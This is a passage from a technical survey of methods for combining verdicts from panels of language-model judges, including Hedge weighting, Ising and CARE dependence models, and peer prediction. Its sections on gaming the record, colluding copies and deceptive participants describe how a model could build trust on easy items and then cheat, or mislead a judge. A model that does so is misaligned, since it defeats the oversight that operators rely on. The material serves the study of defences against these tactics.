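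Ai and colleagues adapt the rule to language models without asking the models for predictions. They use a large set of questions to calculate how likely model A is to choose an option given what model B chose. They average these probabilities over the other models to predict A's vote, then add up the predictions for all models to get each option's expected support. The rule picks the option whose actual votes most exceed its expected support.

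However, a vote for an option also raises its expected support. When two accurate models agree, each one's answer strongly predicts the other's, so the rule treats their agreement as unsurprising and discounts it. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers choose the wrong option, the vote is tied 2–2. The expected support is 2.33 votes for the correct option and 1.67 for the wrong one, so the rule picks the wrong one.

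The inverse rule calculates expected support as if every other model had given a different answer from its actual one. In the same tie, the correct option's expected support falls to 1.67 votes, so its two actual votes exceed that number. With two options, this is equivalent to adding the predicted votes to the actual ones instead of subtracting them, so models whose answers predict each other gain influence. Across all cases in this example, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and the original rule is right 75% of the time.

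Ai and colleagues prove that, under conditional independence, the correct option's average lead is largest with the inverse rule and smallest with the original one. They say the original rule does poorly because it was designed to correct widespread mistakes that an informed minority can see through, and language models are less prone to such mistakes than human crowds. But a larger average lead does not guarantee more correct answers, and the original rule's experimental results varied by test. It lost to majority voting in all 16 panels on MMLU, a test of four-option knowledge questions, but won in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback, where models choose the better of two responses.

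The main comparison used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. In a third dataset, ARMMAN, the task was to predict whether women enrolled in an Indian maternal-health programme would listen to their next recorded message. The table gives accuracy, with the log-odds weights estimated without an answer key.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
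| Original surprisingly popular rule | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Inverse rule | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Estimated log-odds weights | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The estimated weights scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than majority voting and less than 0.6 points higher than Dawid–Skene. On MMLU, the best single model still did better. Panels with weaker members gained more. The largest gain was 14.2 points, in an ARMMAN panel that combined Phi-4 with three weak models, where majority voting reached 70.1% and the first version of the method reached 84.3%. A second version, which scores each model against the inverse rule's answers, reached only 68.5% on the same panel. Label-free estimates can therefore go badly wrong when most of the panel is weak.

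### Weights that update as outcomes arrive

In some settings, the operator learns the correct answer after each decision, such as whether a forecast came true or a patch worked in use. The operator can then adjust the models' weights as the record grows, without assuming anything about how the models err.

The simplest method assumes that one model never errs. The operator follows the majority and removes every model that was wrong. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) describes this as the halving algorithm, because the operator removes at least half of the remaining models each time the majority is wrong. With n models, the panel makes at most log2(n) mistakes. The weighted majority algorithm does not assume a perfect model. When a model errs, the operator reduces its weight by a fixed fraction instead of removing it.

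A fixed rule of this kind can make about twice as many errors as the best model. Suppose two models always disagree, and an adversary who knows the rule makes the rule's choice wrong every time. After 1,000 rounds the rule has made 1,000 errors, but one of the models has made at most 500. Choosing a model at random, with probabilities set by the weights, removes this weakness.

Hedge, a standard randomised version, gives each model a probability proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the number of errors it has made so far and η is a learning rate. It draws one model from these probabilities and follows its answer. When the outcome arrives, it multiplies the weight of every model that was wrong by e^(−η). Its regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best single model in hindsight. With N models and T rounds, a suitable η keeps the expected regret to at most

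sqrt(T × ln N / 2)

For nine models and 1,000 rounds, this is about 33 errors. The corresponding η is 0.13, so each error reduces a model's weight by about 12%.

The proof tracks the models' total weight, which starts at N. Whenever Hedge is likely to err, much of the weight is on models that are wrong, so the total shrinks. But the total never falls below the weight of the best model, which is e^(−ηL*) if that model makes L* errors. Together, these limits keep the expected regret to at most ln(N)/η + ηT/8, and the best choice of η, sqrt(8 ln N / T), gives the formula above. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also uses models whose errors are coin flips to show that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Not knowing T in advance raises the bound to sqrt(T × ln N), or about 47 errors in the example.

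This argument doesn't require the models to be independent. Even if they share every flaw, copy each other or collude, Hedge's expected number of errors is at most about 33 more than the best model's. The textbook covers only errors fixed in advance, but the inequality behind the proof holds for any sequence of errors, including one produced by a coalition that reacts to past weights. The bound does require that the coalition not know which model Hedge will draw in the current round.

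Hedge is guaranteed only to approach the accuracy of the best model, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a misconception that all nine models share. Hedge also depends on outcomes, which may arrive late or never for a question such as whether a patch has closed a security hole. And the bound limits the number of errors, regardless of which items they fall on, so a coalition could make its errors on the items that matter most.

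### Gaming the record

Weighting models by past accuracy can give a strategic model a reason to misreport its beliefs. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who want as much weight as possible. Suppose the weighting rule penalises each forecast by its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has a 49% chance then maximises its expected weight by reporting 0%. If a second forecaster believes and reports 100%, the average report is 50% instead of the 74.5% that honest reports would give. A language model would face the same incentive if its training reward rose with its weight.

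If the penalty is instead the square of the distance, a forecaster that cares about its own weight does best by reporting what it believes. But Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that a forecaster's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Suppose one forecaster believes the chance is 50% while at least two others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight too, so each unit of weight the first forecaster keeps is a larger share of the total. It therefore raises its expected share by reporting more than 50%.

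Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive by penalising each forecaster only for the difference between its own loss and the panel's weighted average loss. The shares then add up to 1 without rescaling. The guarantee is looser, at 2 × sqrt(T × ln N), or about 94 for nine models and 1,000 rounds. But on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, the regret was almost the same as with a standard algorithm. The main result covers only forecasters that look one round ahead, so it doesn't deter a model that builds up trust to use later.

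Such a model could earn its record on easy items. If it has been right on 198 of 200, its weight is 4.60. Three honest models with 80% accuracy have a combined weight of 4.16, so it can outvote them with a wrong answer on an item that matters. That error lowers its weight only to 4.19, which is enough to outvote them once more. Online marketplaces have the same problem. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) cites Kerr and Cohen's 2006 account of "value imbalance", in which a seller is honest on small sales and cheats on very large ones. The tactic works because the reputation system counts every rating equally, whatever the sale was worth.

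One remedy is to weight each item by what is at stake. If an error counts as a loss of 1 on the most important items and 0.01 on trivial ones, Hedge's guarantee applies to the total loss, and a run of trivial successes adds little weight. The first serious error still gets through because the weights change only afterwards. Limiting what any one model can decide reduces the damage. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) describes a marketplace model, Trunits, that limits the value of a transaction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes value caps and mandatory oversight for AI agents with low trust, but a model that has built up high trust over time would escape those limits. An operator can also cap every model's weight so that none can outvote the rest of the panel.

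Another remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) recommends this against participants that alternate between good and bad behaviour to stay above a threshold. A plain tally of valid and false reports is too lenient, as the starting values in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) show. A new agent begins as if it had made two valid reports and one false one, which gives it a reputation of 2/3. A single false report lowers this to 1/2, but after 97 valid reports, the same false report would lower the agent's reputation only from 99% to 98%. An agent could also make one report in three false forever and keep its starting reputation. If each false report counted five times, it could keep that reputation only if no more than one report in eleven were false.

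A model that has lost its reputation may also return under a new name, which *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) calls re-entry. Giving newcomers little weight makes re-entry less attractive, but it also means that good new models have little influence for longer.

### Leaving a model out of its own consensus

When an operator uses the panel's consensus as the answer key, each model helps set the standard it is judged by. Three models that flip coins on yes/no questions will each agree with the majority 75% of the time, which looks like real accuracy. The operator can correct for this by comparing each model only with the others. On items where the other two coin-flippers agree, the third matches them 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

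Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this leave-one-out method in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* to measure how models score their own work. Five models wrote explanations of the payment risks of different types of merchant, then scored all five sets out of 10. Wang and colleagues compared each model's score with the average of the other four. Including the model's own score in the average would have shrunk every gap by a fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the others' average and Grok 4 0.71 above, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored theirs 0.33 and 0.31 below. Hiding the writers' names reduced the gaps by about a quarter on average but reversed none of them.

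Leaving a model out of the consensus used to judge it does not correct bias in that consensus. When 26 payment experts scored the same explanations, the models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than theirs. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looked too harsh compared with the model consensus, were the closest to the human scores. The method also does not stop two colluding models from raising each other's scores, because each is still part of the consensus used to judge the other. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for models that debate, therefore limits the influence of groups of agents that run on the same underlying model.

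### Records from another domain

A model's accuracy on one kind of task may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Ahn notes that the most reliable judge of one quality, such as a summary's coherence, can be among the least reliable judges of another, such as its relevance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore proposes replacing a single reputation score with separate credentials for specific contexts.

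Separate records are less precise because each rests on fewer items. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 3 points on a test of 200 items and about 9 points on a test of 20. Statisticians usually handle this with shrinkage, which pulls each domain's estimate toward the model's overall record, more strongly where there are fewer items. AGORA similarly shares information across the qualities it rates by learning how they are correlated. This raised its correlation with human ratings by 0.004 to 0.011 on the summary and dialogue datasets.

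Shrinkage also creates a vulnerability, because trust that a model earns in one domain carries over to domains where it has no record. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) therefore treats the amount of shrinkage as a security setting. Less shrinkage limits how much trust carries over, but the operator then has to collect more outcomes in each domain before the weights are reliable.

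## Discounting agreement between models that are not independent

Suppose models A and B are copies of one model and always give the same answer. They are right on 70% of yes/no questions. Model C is independent of them and right on 80%. A and B answer yes, C answers no, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Under the log-odds rule, each yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and C's no divides them by 4. An operator who treats all three models as independent gets odds of 2.33 × 2.33 / 4 = 1.36, a 58% chance that yes is correct. But B always repeats A, so its vote adds no evidence and the copies should count once. That gives odds of 2.33/4 = 0.58, a 37% chance, so the verdict changes to no.

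The operator used the correct accuracy for every model but reached the wrong verdict by counting one piece of evidence twice. More copies make the mistake worse. If thirty copies of a 55% model voted yes against C, the same calculation would put the chance of yes at 99%, when it is 23%. Anyone who can add models to a panel could therefore gain influence by running one model many times. To prevent this, a weighting rule should give the same verdict when someone adds a copy of a model already on the panel.

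Deleting identical models achieves this for exact copies, but a small change to a copy's prompt would get around it. Real models are also often related without being identical. Suppose B repeats A's answer with probability s and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. The correlation between their errors is then s, and their two yes votes multiply the odds by

(0.49 + 0.21s) / (0.09 + 0.21s)

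This is 5.4 when s is 0 and 2.33 when s is 1. It falls below 4 once s exceeds about 0.21, and C should then win. The average correlation in Kohli's panel of nine judges was 0.39, so ordinary levels of shared error are enough to reverse a verdict like this one.

### The Ising model

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, account for partial dependence with a model that physicists first used for magnets. It gives each judge a bias, which sets how readily the judge votes yes, and each pair of judges a coupling, which sets how strongly their votes go together. A positive coupling makes a joint yes more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For a given correct answer,

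P(votes) = exp(biases of the judges that voted yes + couplings of the pairs that both voted yes) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible vote patterns add up to 1. With every coupling at 0, the votes are independent.

The biases and couplings can have one set of values when the correct answer is yes and another when it is no. Dividing the two probabilities and taking logarithms gives

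log-odds of yes = constant + bias differences of the judges that voted yes + coupling differences of the pairs that both voted yes

Each difference is the value when yes is correct minus the value when no is correct. The constant combines the starting odds with the two values of Z.

If the couplings are the same whichever answer is correct, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote, but with different weights than if the models were independent. When A and B have s = 0.5, the odds that A says yes, for a fixed correct answer, are 10.5 times higher when B says yes than when B says no. This corresponds to a coupling of ln(10.5) = 2.35 and reduces each model's log-odds weight from 0.85 to 0.56. Their combined weight of 1.12 is less than C's 1.39, so the verdict is no. As s approaches 1, each weight approaches 0.42, so two exact copies together have the weight of one model.

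In general, the right weight for a judge's vote depends on all the other judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which judges 1 and 3 usually vote together and judge 2 usually votes differently. Judge 1 votes no, and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A rule that uses how often each judge votes yes when the answer is yes and when it is no, but assumes the judges are independent, puts the probability of yes at 97%, while the correct figure is 4%. Judge 2 votes yes on 38% of items whose answer is yes and only 3% of the others, so its vote looks like strong evidence for yes. But given the other two votes, it divides the odds of yes by about 8. The example is contrived, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right, but it shows that a judge's record alone may not be enough to tell whether its yes vote should raise or lower the probability of yes.

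The best rule needs pair terms when the couplings depend on the correct answer. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time. They err independently on true claims, but their votes on false claims have a 0.9 correlation, perhaps because the same tricks fool both. Two approvals multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 1.8, while a split vote multiplies them by 10, because these judges rarely disagree about a false claim. No weighted vote can reproduce this pattern. If both judges have positive weights, a split always scores lower than two approvals.

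### Errors that more judges do not remove

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of dependence, a rule that assumes independence keeps a fixed error rate however many judges the operator adds, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero. This can happen even when each judge is better than chance on both true and false claims.

The following made-up panel meets the theorem's conditions. The judges' votes are strongly correlated on true claims: about 90% of judges approve in four cases out of five, and only about 10% approve in the fifth. Their votes are less correlated on false claims, which about 30% approve. Each judge therefore approves 74% of true claims and 30% of false ones. When 10% of a large panel approves a claim, a rule that assumes independence gives a very high probability that the claim is false, because 10% is far closer to 30% than to 74%. The rule therefore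 rejects a fifth of all true claims, and a larger panel raises the probability it gives to these wrong verdicts.

Balasubramanian and colleagues use the term "wrong-sign" agreement mode for cases in which the judges agree strongly on the wrong answer. The best rule classifies a claim as true if nearly all the judges vote the same way, whether for or against it, and as false if they split about 70 to 30.

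That rule works only because the panel polarises on true claims and not on false ones. If the judges agreed strongly on wrong answers equally often for true and false claims, a near-unanimous vote would look the same whether it was right or wrong, so no rule based on the votes could correct the wrong ones. This is the case for the earlier made-up panel, in which one item in eight is misleading, if true and false claims are equally common and equally likely to mislead.

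Another of their theorems covers a hidden factor, such as difficulty, that shifts every judge's vote on an item. With many judges, the best rule and the rule that assumes independence both compare the share of yes votes to a cutoff, but assuming independence can put the cutoff in the wrong place. In their model, if the judges lean toward neither answer and both answers are equally common, both cutoffs are at one half, so modelling the dependence has no benefit.

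### Tests of the Ising model

Balasubramanian and colleagues fit the model with an alternating procedure like Dawid–Skene's. Calculating Z is impractical for large panels, so they estimate the couplings by predicting each judge's vote from the others' votes. With six judges, the version whose couplings depend on the answer has 12 biases and 30 couplings. With 32 judges, it has 64 biases and 992 couplings, so large panels need much more data.

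The experiment used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes/no tasks. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was correct. Accuracies are averages over 20 trials, each fitted on 1,000 to 3,000 items.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
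| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, couplings that depend on the answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

On relevance, the full model's error rate was 10%, compared with 18% for the weighted vote. Most of that gain came from allowing couplings, and letting them depend on the answer cut the error rate by two percentage points. On summaries, where about half the items were correct, the judges started not far above chance, and the full model was still wrong on almost a third of items.

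Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the method without an answer key, but they tuned its settings by hand "for best performance". An operator without labelled items could not tell which settings perform best and might see smaller gains. The comparison also omits the best single judge, which often beats the panel in other studies.

### Modelling a shared bias separately from quality

Averaging the judges' scores with equal weights reduces only the part of their error that differs from judge to judge. Li and colleagues found that, in a panel of 32 judges, 34% to 44% of the variation in the judges' deviations from human labels lay along a shared direction that averaging preserves. If the deviations were unrelated, the share would be about 3%. On a separate test with toxic comments, the measured share was 57%.

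Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to identify the source of this shared variation. They model judges' scores as the result of an item's true quality, direct links between particular judges, and confounders. A confounder here is a hidden feature, such as the length of an answer, that affects many judges' scores without being part of quality. For numerical scores, their method, CARE-SVD, has four steps:

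1. Calculate the covariances between judges' scores and invert the matrix. Each entry of the inverse shows how closely two judges' scores are related after accounting for all the other judges.
2. Split this matrix into two parts. One is mostly zeros and captures links between particular pairs, such as two versions of the same model. The other captures a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
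3. Separate the hidden factors and treat the strongest as quality.
4. Weight the judges by how strongly they respond to that factor.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, sorts items into four hidden types: good or bad, each with or without the confounder. It divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, multiplies scores from the three groups, and averages the products over all items. Under the method's assumptions, these averages determine how each judge scores each type, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an item is good.

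Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD's error was 5% to 33% lower than a plain average's. The results were more mixed on six other datasets: Civil Comments, which asks whether a comment is toxic, and five that ask which of two responses people preferred.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
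|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Civil Comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three. An operator would need some labelled items to choose between them. Zhao and colleagues also set aside 15% of the data, with labels, to tune both versions. Dawid–Skene fell about 15 points below majority voting on both PKU datasets, which shows how badly a method that assumes independence can perform when the models are related.

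There is some evidence that the confounders correspond to real features. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, but on PKU-Safer the confounder's correlation with length was only 0.12.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on biases they knew were present. Adding a fake citation to a response changed the judges' average score by 0.33 points out of 10 and CARE's score by 0.23. In another test, the judges saw wrong answers consisting of little more than a stock phrase. When the phrase was "Thought process:", the majority accepted 67% of these answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. CARE-Tensor helped less with a "step by step" opening, accepting 39% of the answers compared with the majority's 57%.

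### Weights based on the covariance of errors

With an answer key, an operator can measure the correlations between the judges' errors directly. The usual way to turn them into weights comes from Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios, where the aim is to combine assets so that their risks offset each other:

weights ∝ inverse of the error covariance matrix × a column of ones

If judges A, B and C have equal error rates, A and B have an error correlation of 0.9, and C is uncorrelated with both, then A and B each get 26% of the weight and C gets 49%. This weighting rightly counts A and B as roughly one judge, because they make mostly the same errors.

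With this method, small errors in the correlations can produce very different weights. Suppose A and B still have a correlation of 0.9, and C has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. The weights are then 26%, 26% and 47%. If the measured correlation between B and C is 0.6 instead, B's weight drops to zero and A's rises to 50%. At 0.7, B's weight is −45%, so its yes counts as a no. With 100 test items, an error of 0.1 in a measured correlation is not unusual.

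Kohli tested such weights on the nine-judge panel, using inverse correlations instead of covariances. The tests covered three sets of language inference items and RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. Kohli used the answer key to calculate both the accuracy weights and the inverse-correlation weights, then scored each set on items not used to calculate it.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
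|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Inverse-correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The inverse-correlation weights closed 21% of the gap to the independent panel on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Kohli therefore considers them unstable. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges' shared errors, which no weighting scheme can make up for.

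Covariance-based weights did better in *JudgeMoE* (2026), where they beat the other baselines that use the same weights for every item. They may be more reliable there because the method combines each judge's probabilities for the possible scores, which carry more information than single votes.

### Do the results conflict?

The Ising model's gains are too large for Kohli's conclusion to hold as a general rule. On relevance, the full model raised accuracy from the majority vote's 80% to 90%. An independent panel could have scored at most 100%, so the model closed at least half of the gap between the majority vote and an independent panel. By the same reasoning, the Ising model closed at least 32% of the gap on toxicity and 20% on summaries.

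Part of the explanation is that Kohli's stable methods could barely differ from a majority vote. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%. With weights that similar, any five judges outvote the other four, so the accuracy weights could only break ties. Dawid–Skene, which used no answer key, produced the 11% figure on AlphaNLI. The accuracy weights did use an answer key but never closed more than 1% of the gap. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed between 33% and 46% of the gap on every set except MNLI. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kohli identified the best judge on the same items, but they show that better weights were possible.

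Kohli did not test the Ising model or CARE. CARE's confounders don't have to follow family lines, since judges from every developer may prefer long answers, so the argument that CARE would face the same limit can't rest on the finding that judges from the same family are only slightly more correlated than others. The low effective number of votes doesn't show this either, because it measures how much averaging reduces error, and a rule that uses the pattern of votes can sometimes reduce error further. In the made-up panel with the wrong-sign mode, the best rule relies on the same dependence that makes the effective number low.

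The tasks probably matter as well. Balasubramanian et al. and Zhao et al. both used toxic comments from the same source, though with different samples and judges. Majority voting was right on 69% in both studies, while the best dependence-aware method reached 79% in the first and 78% in the second. The improvement may come from correcting a shared tendency among judges to flag too many comments or too few, which a method can do across the whole dataset. Many of the shared errors in Kohli's panel fell on items that divided human annotators, where such a general correction helps less.

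The panels also differed. Zhao and colleagues used small models, including several sizes from the same family, so their panels may have had more redundancy for a method to remove. Kohli's judges were stronger and had similar accuracies. On MNLI and SNLI they also chose among three answers, while the Ising tests used two. Extending the Ising model to three answers would add parameters, and Kohli had only 1,000 items per dataset to estimate them.

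These differences could explain much of the disagreement, but no study has run all the methods on the same votes. An operator with a few hundred labelled items can compare the methods on their own panel, using the best single judge as a baseline.

### Assumptions that separate quality from bias

Scores alone are not always enough to identify which shared factor is quality. Suppose one judge's score is quality plus length and another's is quality minus length, where quality and length are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. The scores would then have the same distribution as if each judge responded to a single hidden feature that the other ignored. Any method that works only from the scores therefore has to assume something about what quality looks like.

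Zhao and colleagues assume that the judges' sensitivities to different factors are orthogonal, meaning that the factors affect the judges in non-overlapping ways. In the simplest case, each judge responds to only one factor. Real judges probably respond to both quality and length, and the method tolerates small departures from the assumption. It also assumes that quality is the strongest shared factor. If the judges respond more to length than to quality, CARE's quality estimate will measure length instead.

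As a fallback, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor that affects all competent judges about equally. This would rule out a preference that only a few judges have. But if every model learned the same preference from similar training data, that preference would pass the check as easily as quality does.

The Ising model has a similar problem when the operator fits it without labels. It divides items into two groups by their patterns of votes, and the operator assumes the answer is yes for one group and no for the other. The groups could instead reflect another difference, such as between easy and hard items. Even if the groups match the two answers, the operator can tell which is which only by assuming, as with Dawid–Skene, that most judges are usually right.

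A small set of items with human ratings can replace some of these assumptions, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using one when quality may not be the strongest factor. The set must include items where quality and the suspected bias disagree, such as good short answers and bad long ones. If all the good answers in the set are also long, both factors will match the human ratings, and the comparison won't show which one is quality.

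These methods do not fully protect a panel against someone who adds copies of a model on purpose. They use past items to estimate which models depend on each other, so they discount copies only if the copies have behaved alike. The owner of thirty copies could make them differ at random on ordinary items, which would somewhat lower each copy's measured accuracy, and then have them all vote together on the one item the owner cares about.

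## Scoring models by how well their answers predict others' answers

Weighting rules take the models' answers as given. If the models learn from rewards, an operator can also try to improve the answers by choosing what to reward. Peer prediction is a family of methods that do this without an answer key. The operator rewards a model when its answer helps to predict another model's answer. If both models investigated the same question independently, the truth connects their findings, so an honest report from one should make the other's answer easier to predict.

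### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme rewards two models whenever they agree. Suppose 90% of claims are true, and two independent checkers are each 80% accurate. When one checker finds a flaw in a claim, the claim still has a 69% chance of being true, because false claims are rare. The other checker therefore has a 62% chance of approving it, so the first checker's expected reward is higher if it approves too. If both checkers maximize their expected reward this way, they approve every claim, and their agreement gives the operator no information.

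In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed rewarding a checker for how well its report predicts another checker's report instead. The operator converts each report into a forecast of the other checker's report. In the example, a checker approves 74% of all claims, so the forecast probability of approval starts at 74%. An approval raises it to 78%, and a rejection lowers it to 62%. The operator then scores the first checker by the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other checker's actual report. On average, this score is highest when the forecast matches what the first checker expects. A checker that found a flaw expects the other to approve with 62% probability, so it now does best by rejecting the claim.

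As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning no checker gains by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. This holds only if the checkers have the same beliefs about the claims and each other's accuracy. Other equilibria exist, including some in which the reports carry no information, and these can give the checkers scores at least as high. The operator also has to know the probabilities in the example to calculate the forecasts.

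Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes that last requirement by collecting both answers and predictions of others' answers, as the surprisingly popular rule does. Participants earn more for accurate predictions and for giving surprisingly popular answers. The original version guarantees an honest equilibrium only for an infinite number of participants, but later versions work with small groups.

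Other methods compare answers across many questions instead of asking for predictions. The correlated agreement mechanism rewards two participants for giving the same answer to a question, then subtracts how often their answers to different questions match. Checkers that approve everything score zero, because their answers to different questions match just as often. The honest checkers in the example agree on 68% of claims and would match 62% of the time across different claims, so they score slightly above zero. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and Schoenebeck, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings, where participants score higher when they put pairs of items in the same order.

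### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea to free-form answers from language models. They call the models under test participants. A separate model, the expert, makes the predictions. The algorithm has six steps for each question:

1. Every participant answers the question on its own.
2. One participant becomes the source, whose answer will receive a score, and another becomes the target, whose answer the expert has to predict.
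3. The expert calculates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's answer. This is P(target).
4. The expert repeats the calculation after reading the source's answer, which gives P(target | source).
5. The source earns log P(target | source) − log P(target).
6. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 for every combination of source, target and expert, and adds up each participant's scores.

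If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns log 2, or 1 bit in base 2. If it lowers that probability, the source loses points. The expert never judges whether an answer is correct. It first reads both participants' answers to three earlier questions, which show how they tend to respond. The answers include written reasoning, which accounts for most of their length and therefore most of the score.

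If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the average score over many questions is the mutual information between the two participants' answers. This measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other, and is 0 if the answers are independent. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses the same quantity to compare models and notes that the reference answers need not be correct.

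Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this score, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The experts have a separate reward for reporting accurate probabilities. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. This assumption is unrealistic for models with different training data.

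A second theorem replaces this assumption with large and varied pools. The models' beliefs can differ by a limited amount, as long as they are all random draws from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by being dishonest on its own, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

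In this formula, I is the limit on how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, L is the limit on how far two models can differ in the log-probability they give an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I and L are both 1, there are four possible answers, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives about 284 participants and 284 experts. Smaller pools may work, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The experiments used far smaller pools, in one case three participants and one expert.

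### Experiments with weak experts

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each.

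This recovered most of the lost accuracy without an answer key. It also worked better than training on the ratings of a model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four copies were honest, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if most participants were deceptive.

Another set of experiments tested how well the scores separated honest and deceptive versions of the same model. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Model judges, which rated each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

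Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the target's answer without much help, while a weak one has to rely on the source. A misleading source therefore loses more points with a weak expert, because it makes that expert's prediction worse. They found the same trend with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

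The advantage disappears with stronger experts. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The best judge also did better than the best expert, so peer prediction is mainly useful when every available judge is much weaker than the models under test. All these correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes/no variable. Across subject areas, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50, but ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues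 recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of labelled questions, so in practice the method still needs some known answers.

The theorems also don't explain all the results. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, two answers predict each other equally well, so two participants that the expert scores only against each other should tie, even if one is deceptive. But when Qiu and colleagues paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The copies probably don't tie because the experts' predictions are imperfect, so it is hard to know in advance which experts will score honest answers higher.

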